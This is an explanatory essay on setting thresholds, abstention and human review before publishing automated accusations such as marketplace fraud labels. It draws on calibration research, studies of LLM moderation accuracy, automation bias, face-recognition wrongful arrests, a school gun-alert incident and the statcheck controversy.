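Machines that can hand a case to a person have a third option besides publishing and staying silent. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this option in 1957 and 1970 while studying the automatic recognition of printed characters. Chow's rule treats all errors as equally bad. If handing over a case is t times as bad as an error, where t is a fraction, the machine should do so whenever the probability of its best answer is below 1 − t. If t is 0.2, it should hand over every case where its best answer is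 less than 80 percent likely.

False accusations and missed fraudsters aren't equally bad, so the marketplace needs an uneven version of the rule. Suppose a review costs 0.2 of a missed fraud, which is 100 dollars if a missed fraud costs 500, and the reviewer is always right. The expected harms, in missed frauds, are:

- silence: p
- publishing without review: 19 × (1 − p)
- review: 0.2

Review is better than silence when p is above 0.20, and better than automatic publication when 19 × (1 − p) is more than 0.2, which means p is below about 0.99. The operator should therefore stay silent below 0.20, review cases between 0.20 and 0.99, and publish automatically only above 0.99.

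Having reviewers raises the bar for automatic publication from 0.95 to 0.99. At a probability of 0.95, publishing and silence would each do an expected harm of 0.95, and a review does the job for 0.2. The same happens at other cost ratios:

| Cost ratio | Publish above, without reviewers | Review from | Publish automatically above, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
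| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 50 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.996 |

For a model trained on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases, the marketplace's review band covers raw scores from about 0.98 to 0.99995. Almost nobody will score higher, so a person would review nearly every label before it appeared.

Under the rule, reviewing everything the model flags can also be wasteful. The marketplace's model flags 24,400 sellers, of whom 18 percent are guilty. Reviewing them all would cost as much as 4,880 missed frauds but prevent only 4,500. The operator should review the higher-scoring flags and drop the rest.

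Reviewers make mistakes, and fraudsters keep trading while their cases wait in the queue. Both raise the true cost of a review, which narrows the review band. If a review cost 0.95 times as much as a missed fraud, the band would disappear.

### Capping the false-positive rate directly

Everything above depends on good probabilities. An operator that doesn't trust its probabilities can cap the false-positive rate using only the order of the scores. This follows the Neyman-Pearson principle of fixing the highest acceptable rate for the worse error and then making the other error as rare as possible. The policy cap that Jabarian and Imas used to compare detectors follows the same principle.

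Choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate in a sample under a cap does not reliably keep the true rate under it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times with a cap of 5 percent, and the true rate exceeded the cap in about half the runs. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

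Their alternative needs a cap, α, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside n innocent cases that played no part in training, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold at the k-th score would exceed the cap. This is at most the probability of getting k or more heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α.
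4. Use the lowest rank at which that chance is no more than δ.

The strictest threshold this method allows is the highest innocent score, where the chance of exceeding the cap is (1 − α)^n. With δ at 5 percent, a cap of 5 percent requires at least 59 innocent cases. A cap of 1 in 4,200 requires about 12,600, the same as the rule of three gave for a test with no false labels. With about 19,900 cases, the operator can use the second-highest score, which catches more fraudsters. The operator doesn't need a second set of cases to confirm the cap, because the calculation already accounts for choosing the threshold on the first set.

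Tong and colleagues guarantee that the true false-positive rate will be under the cap in at least 95 percent of such calibrations. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores, provided the innocent cases are independent, come from the population that the model will screen, and really are innocent. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that the method becomes too conservative when some labels are wrong. A random sample of 12,700 sellers would include about 64 fraudsters, and if they were left in, the highest "innocent" score would probably belong to one of them. The system would then label hardly anyone. To avoid this, the operator can investigate sellers from the highest score downwards until it finds an honest one, and use that seller's score as the threshold.

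A threshold set to cap the false-positive rate still holds that cap when the proportion of guilty cases changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with scores that follow two overlapping bell curves. A threshold of 1.65 gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent whatever the proportion of guilty cases. The threshold that minimises total errors changes with that proportion. When guilty cases are twice as common as innocent ones, it is 0.65, which gives a false-positive rate of 25.7 percent.

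The cap does not control precision. If the number of fraudsters halves, the marketplace publishes as many false labels as before but half as many correct ones. An overall cap also does not protect each group, though *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) extends the method to enforce a fairness condition between groups. An operator should calculate one threshold from costs and another from the cap, and use the higher.

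### Conformal methods and short texts

Conformal methods also rank a new case against known innocent ones. The operator calculates:

conformal p-value = (1 + number of innocent cases that score at least as high) / (number of innocent cases + 1)

The system labels the case if its p-value is no greater than the cap. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for an innocent person, not the probability that the person is innocent. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that a new innocent case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

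A cap of 1 in 4,200 needs only 4,199 innocent cases here, a third as many as before, because the guarantee is weaker. It keeps the rate of false accusations under the cap on average over many possible calibration samples, but an operator calibrates only once. With 4,199 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that the operator's true rate exceeds the cap. For public accusations, the larger sample is worth collecting.

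*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) combined conformal calibration with abstention for short texts. The study tested three AI-text detectors that need no training of their own because they measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Two used GPT-2, and the third, Binoculars, compares a pair of seven-billion-parameter models. The human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. Llama and Mistral models of seven to eight billion parameters wrote the machine texts. The researchers cut every text to between 10 and 200 tokens and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

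With a threshold set on texts of 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29.4 percent of human texts that were 10 tokens long. Its score is an average over tokens, and an average of a few varies more than an average of many. If human writing has the same mean score at every length, the false-positive rate at length n, for a threshold set at length n₀, is:

new rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations that gives the intended rate at the original length. An intended rate of 1 percent becomes 5 percent at half the length and about 12 percent at a quarter. For one of the GPT-2 detectors, the rate fell instead, to only 1 percent on the shortest human texts, because its mean score for human writing is lower in short texts. Ozaman also found that shortening a text can raise or lower the error rate.

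Setting a separate threshold for each length solved that problem. Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.93 and 5.02 percent for every detector and length. But the detectors then missed many machine texts. Binoculars detected 10.5 percent of them at 10 tokens and 59.1 percent at 200. A GPT-2 detector caught 3.7 percent at 10 tokens, no more than the share of human texts it flagged, so a flag from it at that length was not evidence that a machine wrote the text.

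Janga and Zhan therefore added a rule that replaces every verdict at a given text length with "insufficient evidence at this length" if the detection rate there is clearly below a chosen minimum. The rule depends only on the text's length, not its score, so the guarantee still holds. With a minimum of 80 percent, every detector abstained at every length. With a minimum of 50 percent, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave verdicts.

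Requiring a detector to catch at least 50 percent of machine texts is a good way to stop it from guessing, but meeting that minimum doesn't justify an accusation. Binoculars at 200 tokens has a likelihood ratio of about 12, so its labels would be 95 percent likely to be correct only if more than 60 percent of the screened texts were machine-written. The minimum would also rule out a detector that caught 30 percent of machine texts and almost never flagged a person, even though that detector would be excellent for public labels. An operator should set a minimum likelihood ratio instead.

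The guarantee also applied only to the mixture of sources as a whole. At 50 tokens, one threshold flagged 13.2 percent of the human Wikipedia passages and 0.8 percent of the news passages. A site that calibrated on such a mixture and then screened encyclopedia articles would make far more false accusations than it planned.

### Confidence as a guide to errors

Abstaining when confidence is low helps only if a model's wrong answers tend to be its less confident ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) tested this for content moderation. The benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. Six general-purpose models of 7 to 32 billion parameters chose whether to flag each item, and Hu measured a model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer.

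The models' average confidence was 94 percent, but their average accuracy was 74 percent. They also erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of them but missed 54 percent of harmful ones.

Hu corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a single number fitted on a separate half of the items. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The number ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. If the Llama correction carried over to fraud, a raw score of 0.9997 would mean about a 71 percent chance of fraud on a balanced set of sellers and roughly 1 percent on the marketplace.

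Temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it makes a model's doubts more honest without making them any better at picking out its errors. To test the order itself, Hu removed the least confident half of the items, as if passing them to a reviewer, and measured the error rate on the rest:

| Model | Errors on all items | Errors on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
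| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Abstention helped every model, but even after it removed half the cases, none of the small models was close to accurate enough to accuse anyone. The errors counted here include missed harm as well as false accusations, and harmful items are much rarer on real sites than one in two. Dedicated guard models made fewer false accusations. The best two of the four, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, flagged 3.8 and 4.8 percent of harmless items, but their likelihood ratios were only about 13 or 14, and the marketplace needs a ratio of 3,780.

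In Hu's tests, the models answered A to flag an item and B to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters as a check, the share of harmless actions that OLMo flagged on a set of moral judgements rose from 3 to 73 percent. A threshold therefore applies only to the exact model and prompt it was calibrated on, and changing a word of the prompt means calibrating again.

For small models whose interfaces don't provide token probabilities, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal propose asking each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" among the options. If the answer changes in any way, the system abstains. They tested this on four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 questions for each combination.

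The method reduced the share of all questions answered wrongly from 40 to 20 percent. Asking the model to check its own answer, which also takes two queries, reduced it only to 33 percent. The method abstained on about 29 percent of questions, and in roughly a third of those the original answer had been right. If those lost answers also count as failures, the failure rate fell from 40 to 29 percent. The method still worked on models fine-tuned for the questions, where a check based on token probabilities lost most of its usefulness.

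The filter is attractive because it takes little compute, but about three in ten of the remaining answers were still wrong. The gain also came mostly from models switching among four options. An accusation is usually a yes/no question, which leaves fewer ways to switch, so the gain may not be the same there and needs to be measured.

Consistency and confidence both fail when the model lacks the information to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats whether a question is answerable as separate from how confident the model is. A model that has seen only a seller's listing may still say "yes" twice, with high confidence, when asked whether the seller is a fraudster. The operator therefore has to rule out such questions. Training the model to say "I don't know" is an uncertain remedy, because some studies in the survey found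 that it also made models refuse questions they could answer.

### ClueBot NG on Wikipedia

ClueBot NG, a volunteer-run program on English Wikipedia, has used a capped false-positive rate since 2010. It scores new edits with a small neural network and undoes those it classifies as vandalism. It also leaves a message on the editor's public talk page, so its mistakes are mild public accusations. Its maintainers choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept and derive the threshold from that. They settled on 0.1 percent, and they say the program catches about 40 percent of vandalism at that rate. An earlier, looser setting caught about 55 percent.

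Those figures give a likelihood ratio of 400. If 5 percent of edits were vandalism, about 95 percent of the bot's reversals would be correct. A small model can work here because vandalism is common enough and obvious enough from the text.

Figures from actual use are rougher. In a Wikimedia Foundation analysis, *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, Samwalton9-WMF (2023) counted 150 to 200 reversals a day between September 2022 and June 2023, down from 1,500 to 2,500 in the bot's first years. By June 2023, people had undone about 8 percent of its reversals, compared with about 16 percent at the start. The maintainer replied that neither the model nor the threshold had changed. Limits on the bot's server may explain part of the fall in volume, but the share of wrong labels can evidently change a lot while the threshold stays the same.

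The 8 percent isn't a measured error rate, because vandals sometimes restore their own edits, which raises the figure, and some of the bot's mistakes go unnoticed, which lowers it. A stricter measure counts only reversals that a third person undid. The figure for a different bot, on Simple English Wikipedia, was 6.2 percent in early 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, but that bot made only about 32 reversals in the week studied, so the figure seems to rest on two cases.

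ClueBot NG's real rate of wrongful reversals must also be far below the 0.1 percent cap. People made about 150,000 edits a day on English Wikipedia in 2025. Wrongly reversing 0.1 percent of them would mean 150 mistakes a day, almost as many as the bot's total daily reversals in 2023. The real rate is lower partly because the bot leaves some edits by experienced users alone even when they score highly.

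Wikipedia can tolerate a wrong reversal because any editor can undo it in seconds and the accused is usually only annoyed. The marketplace should set its threshold the way ClueBot NG does, but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is more than four times the rate at which a batch of the marketplace's fraud labels would break even.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

An operator can use a larger model as a middle stage, since it costs more per case than a small one but much less than a person. The small model screens everyone, the larger one rereads the cases the small one flags, and people review only the cases it also flags. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

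Suppose the larger model catches 95 percent of fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest sellers. The marketplace passes it the 4,500 fraudsters and 19,900 honest sellers that the small model flagged. If the two models' errors are independent, the larger model confirms 4,275 fraudsters and about 100 honest sellers, for a precision of 98 percent, which is good enough to publish from. Now suppose instead that the small model also flagged a fifth of the honest sellers that the larger model would wrongly flag. Both models' overall error rates are unchanged, but the larger model now confirms 995 honest sellers, and precision drops to 81 percent, which is too low to publish from.

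Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from much the same text. As a check, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 of the benchmark's items. On 25 items from a benchmark called Aegis, the two models agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the original labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.91 between the models, and 0.68 and 0.61 between each model and the labels. The sample is small, and some of the labels may have been wrong. Even so, an operator would have been misled by treating the second model's agreement as independent confirmation, because the two models were largely repeating one judgement.

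A larger model may not accuse fewer people. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6 percent of harmless items, compared with 15.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model was better overall because it missed much less harm.

The operator should therefore measure the larger model's false-positive rate on honest sellers whom the small model has already flagged. In the example above, that rate is 0.5 percent if the two models' errors are independent and 5 percent if they are shared, but a test on random sellers would give 0.5 percent in both cases.

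### Objections to abstaining

Abstention leaves some wrongdoers unlabelled. If a strict threshold catches 30 percent of the marketplace's fraudsters, 3,500 remain. The rule for setting the threshold already accounts for these misses, because it withholds a label only where the label would do more expected harm than a miss. Someone who finds the result too lenient disagrees with how the rule weighs a false accusation against a miss. The operator can also still act privately when it publishes no label. ClueBot NG leaves more than half of vandalism alone, and human editors deal with much of it.

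A more serious worry is that abstention may affect some groups more than others. If honest newcomers get higher scores than established sellers, more of the newcomers will be left waiting in the review queue. If a model is poor at separating guilty from innocent people in one language, few fraudsters writing in that language will reach the threshold, and their customers will get fewer warnings. Lowering the threshold for that language would produce more warnings but also accuse more innocent people, which is a worse outcome when a false accusation is weighted 19 to 1 against a missed fraudster.

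The operator should record, for each group of sellers, how often the system labels a seller, sends the case for review or takes no action, and should assign extra reviewers to groups on which the model performs poorly. If it has too few innocent cases to test the model on a group, it should withhold automatic labels from the whole group, as Janga and Zhan do for texts of a given length. This gives those sellers' customers less protection, but it keeps the marketplace from learning its error rate by falsely accusing the sellers.

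Finally, people may assume that a seller without a label has been checked and found honest. If 0.5 percent of all sellers are fraudulent and a system catches and labels 30 percent of them, about 0.35 percent of the unlabelled sellers are fraudulent. The absence of a label is therefore slight evidence of honesty, and shoppers who treat it as a safety check will take risks they would otherwise avoid. This harm grows with the number of labels, because shoppers who often see warnings will come to expect one on every fraudulent seller.

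The operator can limit the misunderstanding by saying that it labels only a minority of fraudsters and by never showing unlabelled sellers as "checked". It should not publish the abstentions, because shoppers who see "insufficient evidence" beside one seller's name will infer that somebody suspected fraud. The phrase is harmless when it describes every text under 50 words.

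## Human review before a label is published

At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, a person would check nearly every fraud label before the marketplace published it. The earlier calculation assumed that this reviewer never makes mistakes, but real reviewers do, and the number of false labels they remove depends on how the operator arranges their work.

Reviewers need evidence other than the model's score, such as delivery and refund records, because someone who sees only a listing and a score of 0.97 has little reason to disagree. They also need time to read that evidence and the authority to block a label. They must be accountable for the labels they approve, since otherwise the easiest way to get through a long queue is to approve everything.

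### What a reviewer adds to the marketplace's numbers

The marketplace's model flags 24,400 sellers, of whom 4,500 are fraudsters and 19,900 are honest. If a reviewer clears 90 percent of the honest sellers and wrongly clears 5 percent of the fraudsters, 4,275 correct labels and 1,990 false ones remain, and precision rises from 18 to about 68 percent. At five minutes a flag, the review takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

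The improvement is large, but the labels are still far from fit to publish. If one false label does as much harm as 19 missed fraudsters, the 1,990 false labels do as much harm as 37,810 missed fraudsters, almost nine times the good that the correct labels do. To reach 95 percent precision, the reviewer would have to clear about 98.9 percent of the honest sellers, still at five minutes each.

A stricter threshold helps much more. Suppose the model flagged only half the fraudsters but 0.1 percent of honest sellers. The queue would shrink to 3,495 cases, and after the same reviewer checked them, 2,375 correct labels and about 100 false ones would remain. Precision would be 96 percent, just past the break-even point for a batch. The review would take less than 300 hours. If the operator still paid for 2,000 hours, the reviewer could spend about 35 minutes on each case. Review can't make up for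 a badly set threshold, because the threshold determines how many innocent people are in the queue and how long the reviewer can spend on each case.

The assumed error rates may also understate the reviewer's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisors endorsed 13 to 14 percent of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. A marketplace reviewer who cleared 14 percent of fraudsters would clear 630 instead of 225, though precision would fall only to 66 percent. The study is evidence against assuming that a person is always the better judge, although advising an investor is a different job from checking a flag, and the result concerns missed fraud, not false accusations.

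More review can also mean more missed wrongdoing. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated analysts who check computer-security alerts. When the analysts could check all of the alerts instead of 12 percent, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent, but the detection rate also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent. The simulated analysts recognised only 90 percent of the real attacks they checked, so checking more alerts led them to dismiss more real attacks. These figures follow from the accuracy the simulation assumed and aren't evidence of how real analysts behave.

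### Automation bias

The calculations above treat the reviewer's 90 percent as fixed, but the model's verdict can influence the reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. An operator risks the same behaviour if its reviewers can approve a label with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

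Specialists can also give in to wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25 percent. In 560 judgements with AI advice, they gave up a correct initial estimate for the AI's wrong one 38 times (7 percent) and a wrong estimate for the AI's correct one 29 times. The 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right, so when it was wrong, the experts must have given in more than 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

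*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw advice that could contradict it. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. That mistake is much less harmful for the marketplace, because a reviewer who distrusts the model too much will clear some fraudsters but accuse few honest sellers.

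It is less clear whether professional reviewers would do better than volunteers in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had paid online workers do tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When specialists did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for a small team of fraud investigators, but someone with 24,400 flags to clear at five minutes each is probably more like the online workers.

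### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A number affects people's judgement more when they see it before the evidence than when they see it after. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) asked participants to estimate quantities after reading background information, and gave them a high or low number, the anchor, either before or after the reading. The researchers measured how far each estimate lay from the anchor, as a fraction of the distance from the anchor to the true value. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last, so estimates were closer to an early anchor. The paper reports a moderate effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, although its averages and spreads imply one nearer 0.8. A fraud score at the top of a case file is also a number that the reviewer reads before the evidence, though the anchors in this study weren't AI scores.

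*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older experiment that did use such scores. Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

The model's explanation can mislead in the same way. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigated cases and could depart from a fraud classifier's verdict if it gave reasons. The agent's reasons were coherent and created misplaced confidence, but they did not reflect better judgement. A reviewer should therefore treat a model's written case against a seller as a list of things to check, not a second piece of evidence.

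Review is most likely to help when the reviewer can see something the model missed. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers read the non-hateful tweets among the 0.5 percent that a model scored as most hateful in each language and country. The largest share were offensive but attacked no protected group. Most of the others quoted or mentioned hate speech, or depended on context or spelling. A person who knows the site's rules can often spot a quotation at once.

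A reviewer needs context to judge whether a label is correct. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that carried a label on the social network Bluesky but that most of the study's annotators had judged safe. Some were replies, and the annotators could not assess their tone or intent because they had not seen the preceding conversation. In those cases, nobody can tell whether the label or the annotators were wrong. The Commonwealth Foundation avoided this problem when reviewing its accused prizewinners by looking at drafts and notes that no detector had seen.

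### Face matches that led to arrests

Some failures of human review in police work are well documented. They involved alerts to officials, not public labels, and the consequences were much worse than a lost sale.

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother, over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that police had used face recognition to link her to the suspect. She spent six months in jail, part of it over unrelated probation matters, and got out on Christmas Eve. Her bank records indicated that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crime.

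Lipps sued in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint alleges that an investigator in West Fargo ran a photo from a fake ID through the software, which returned her social media picture as a potential lead. It also alleges that a Fargo detective then sought a warrant without a thorough investigation, although her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the banks' cameras. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case. But in March 2026, the city's police chief at the time had acknowledged "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the tool.

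Jalil Richardson's case is more troubling for anyone designing a review process, because several people did check it. Face recognition at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida matched him at 85 percent to a man who had sold a stolen car. In a statement quoted in Action News Jax's *JSO*, the office said the buyer and the buyer's brother had each picked Richardson out of a photo lineup, and that two judges had found probable cause. It called face recognition "one tool among many".

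Timesheets showed that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. His attorney tried for months to present this evidence before prosecutors dropped the case, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. By then Richardson had spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The lineups did little to test the match. Face recognition selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness is fairly likely to pick the person it selected, guilty or not. The judges then relied partly on the witnesses. Evidence of where Richardson had been that day, such as timesheets, did not depend on his face, and it cleared him. Similarly, a marketplace reviewer can get independent evidence by looking up whether the goods arrived, but not by rereading the listing that the model flagged.

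A higher match score would not have been a safeguard. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports an earlier wrongful arrest in the area after a 93 percent match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count excludes matches that officers checked and discarded, so it can't show how often review fails.

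### A gun alert that staff had already cancelled

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it mistook a student's crumpled crisp packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School. Reviewers correctly concluded that there was no gun, but armed police still came.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert and the police response. The alert went out at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23. They drew their guns on a 16-year-old, handcuffed him and searched him.

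Principals receive these alerts only for information. A school spokesperson initially said the principal hadn't known about the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. Omnilert's monitoring team had looked at the image first and passed it on as a gun, so two sets of human reviewers disagreed about the same picture. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that when the officers looked at it afterwards, several thought it looked more like a bag.

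The superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. That is true of the review step, but the system as a whole sent the accusation to people who could act on it before anyone had finished checking it. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. A marketplace would make an equivalent mistake if it showed a label as "pending review" or sent the flag to customer service staff who might repeat it to buyers.

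### A review protocol

This evidence supports the following procedure for each case:

1. The software keeps the flag from everyone except the reviewer and publishes nothing by default.
2. The reviewer reads the evidence, including at least one source that the model didn't use, and looks for anything that would clear the seller.
3. The reviewer records a verdict before seeing the score or the model's explanation.
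4. To approve a label, the reviewer writes down the evidence for it and signs the entry. Rejecting one takes a single click.
5. A rejection closes the case everywhere. If the score later gives someone a reason to reopen it, a second reviewer starts afresh without seeing the first verdict.

Hiding the score isn't enough, because reviewers still know that the model flagged every case in the queue. The operator should therefore seed the queue with cases about sellers it already knows are innocent. These seeded cases give reviewers a reason to doubt every case and let the operator measure how often reviewers approve a false accusation. The software has to discard the verdicts on seeded cases so that a mistaken approval never reaches a seller's page.

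The seeds should be honest sellers whom the model flagged, since ordinary honest sellers are too easy to clear. The audit of 500 flagged sellers described earlier would supply 408 of them. At the marketplace's current threshold, reviewers can wrongly approve at most 1.1 percent of labels on innocent sellers. By the rule of three, they would have to review about 270 seeds without a mistake to show that they meet this limit. At the stricter threshold, the limit is about 12.6 percent, so about 24 seeds would be enough. The operator should also include some known fraudsters, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every label would get a perfect score.

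The operator should also track how often reviewers overturn flags. With the error rates assumed above, reviewers would overturn 74 percent of flags at the current threshold and 29 percent at the stricter one. If the rate drops towards zero, either the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and their results on the seeds will show which. If the rate stays near 74 percent, the operator should raise the threshold before hiring more reviewers.

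## Wording the label and choosing where it appears

Once a reviewer has approved a label, the operator still has to choose its wording and where it appears. The label can give a verdict ("fraudster") or an observation behind it ("no delivery recorded for 14 orders"), and it can name the seller or only one listing. The operator can indicate doubt with a word such as "likely", with a number, or not at all. The operator can tell the seller before the public or at the same time. It can let search engines index the label, so that it appears in searches for the seller's name, or show it only to shoppers who are about to pay. These choices affect how much harm each mistake does, but not how often the model is wrong.

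In 2016 a researcher used a program called statcheck to write reports on more than 50,000 psychology papers, then posted the reports in a public forum. Statcheck follows fixed rules and is not an AI model, so its critics could work out exactly why it made mistakes. The argument that followed covered nearly every choice an operator faces.

### What statcheck checks

Psychologists usually report a statistical test with three numbers: a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend largely on sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value. The program statcheck searches an article for results in American Psychological Association style, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

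*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018), by one of the program's developers, gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The recomputed p-value is .06, just above the usual cutoff for a significant result, so the program would report a "gross inconsistency". A mismatch that doesn't cross the cutoff is a plain inconsistency. Nuijten and colleagues had found that about half of psychology papers contained at least one inconsistency, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed a conclusion. Most of these inconsistencies were probably innocent copying mistakes.

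Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student who worked with the developers at Tilburg University, ran the program on a larger collection. *688,112 statistical results* describes how Hartgerink extracted that many results from 50,845 articles. Hartgerink then posted the reports on PubPeer, a website where users can discuss published research anonymously. At the time, PubPeer was known mainly for exposing faked data.

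### Why it flagged correct results

Two of the reports concerned papers by Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern. Schmidt (2016) reports in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that the program flagged 18 results in one paper, four of which were real mistakes, and 17 in the other, one of which was a real mistake.

Most of the 30 false alarms had the same cause. Some statistical tests for repeated measurements of the same people rely on an assumption that real data often violate. To compensate, researchers multiply the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which makes the p-value larger. By convention, they report the larger p-value beside the original degrees of freedom and mention the correction in the text. statcheck doesn't account for the correction and recomputes the p-value from the original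 degrees of freedom, so its result doesn't match the reported one. Schmidt correctly reported one p-value as .017, but statcheck computed .00284. statcheck would not have flagged the result if Schmidt had wrongly left out the correction.

The developers knew about this problem but thought it rare, because only 0.3 percent of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. In Schmidt's folder of about 800 papers, the figure was 7.6 percent. The developers' follow-up study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), accepted that corrections were more common than first estimated but concluded that they did not explain the high number of inconsistencies in psychology.

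The program also misreads some results and overlooks others. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) gave a later version 52 invented results, each named with a different upper- or lower-case letter. The program wrongly treated 43 as chi-square tests. It also overlooks a result if the author types a semicolon where the standard style has a comma.

### Reports that found nothing

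Hartgerink posted a report even when the program found no errors. The Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop complained about this in Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies*. She had received an email about a PubPeer discussion of one of her papers, but found only a comment that the paper's statistics contained zero errors.

Hartgerink's defence was that public review of published papers should endorse sound work as well as question it. That is a fair aim, but on a site people visit to read about fraud, even praise links the author's name with fraud. The praise was also weak evidence of sound work, since the program recognised only about 60 percent of results and passed papers that had omitted a necessary correction.

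### A friendly reminder or an accusation

The reports were mildly worded. The one on Schmidt's paper called the mismatched results "potentially incorrect" and ended with a note that they were not definitive and needed checking by hand. Schmidt wrote that authors still could not tell whether they were getting a friendly reminder to copy numbers more carefully or an accusation of scientific misconduct. Although the reports were worded like reminders, their appearance on the website made them look like accusations.

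Some people who passed the story on chose the harsher reading. Boing Boing's *Statcheck* (2016) called the program "a data-fakery algorithm that flagged 50,000 articles". The program had scanned that many, and it can't detect fakery. Readers in the site's forum thread, also titled *Statcheck*, quoted an earlier version's claim that the program had triggered 50,000 retractions, and one pointed out that it mostly finds typing errors. In *rounding in the age of statcheck*, Thoemmes describes a colleague who feared that people would think her finding was false because the program had flagged her paper over what was essentially a rounding error.

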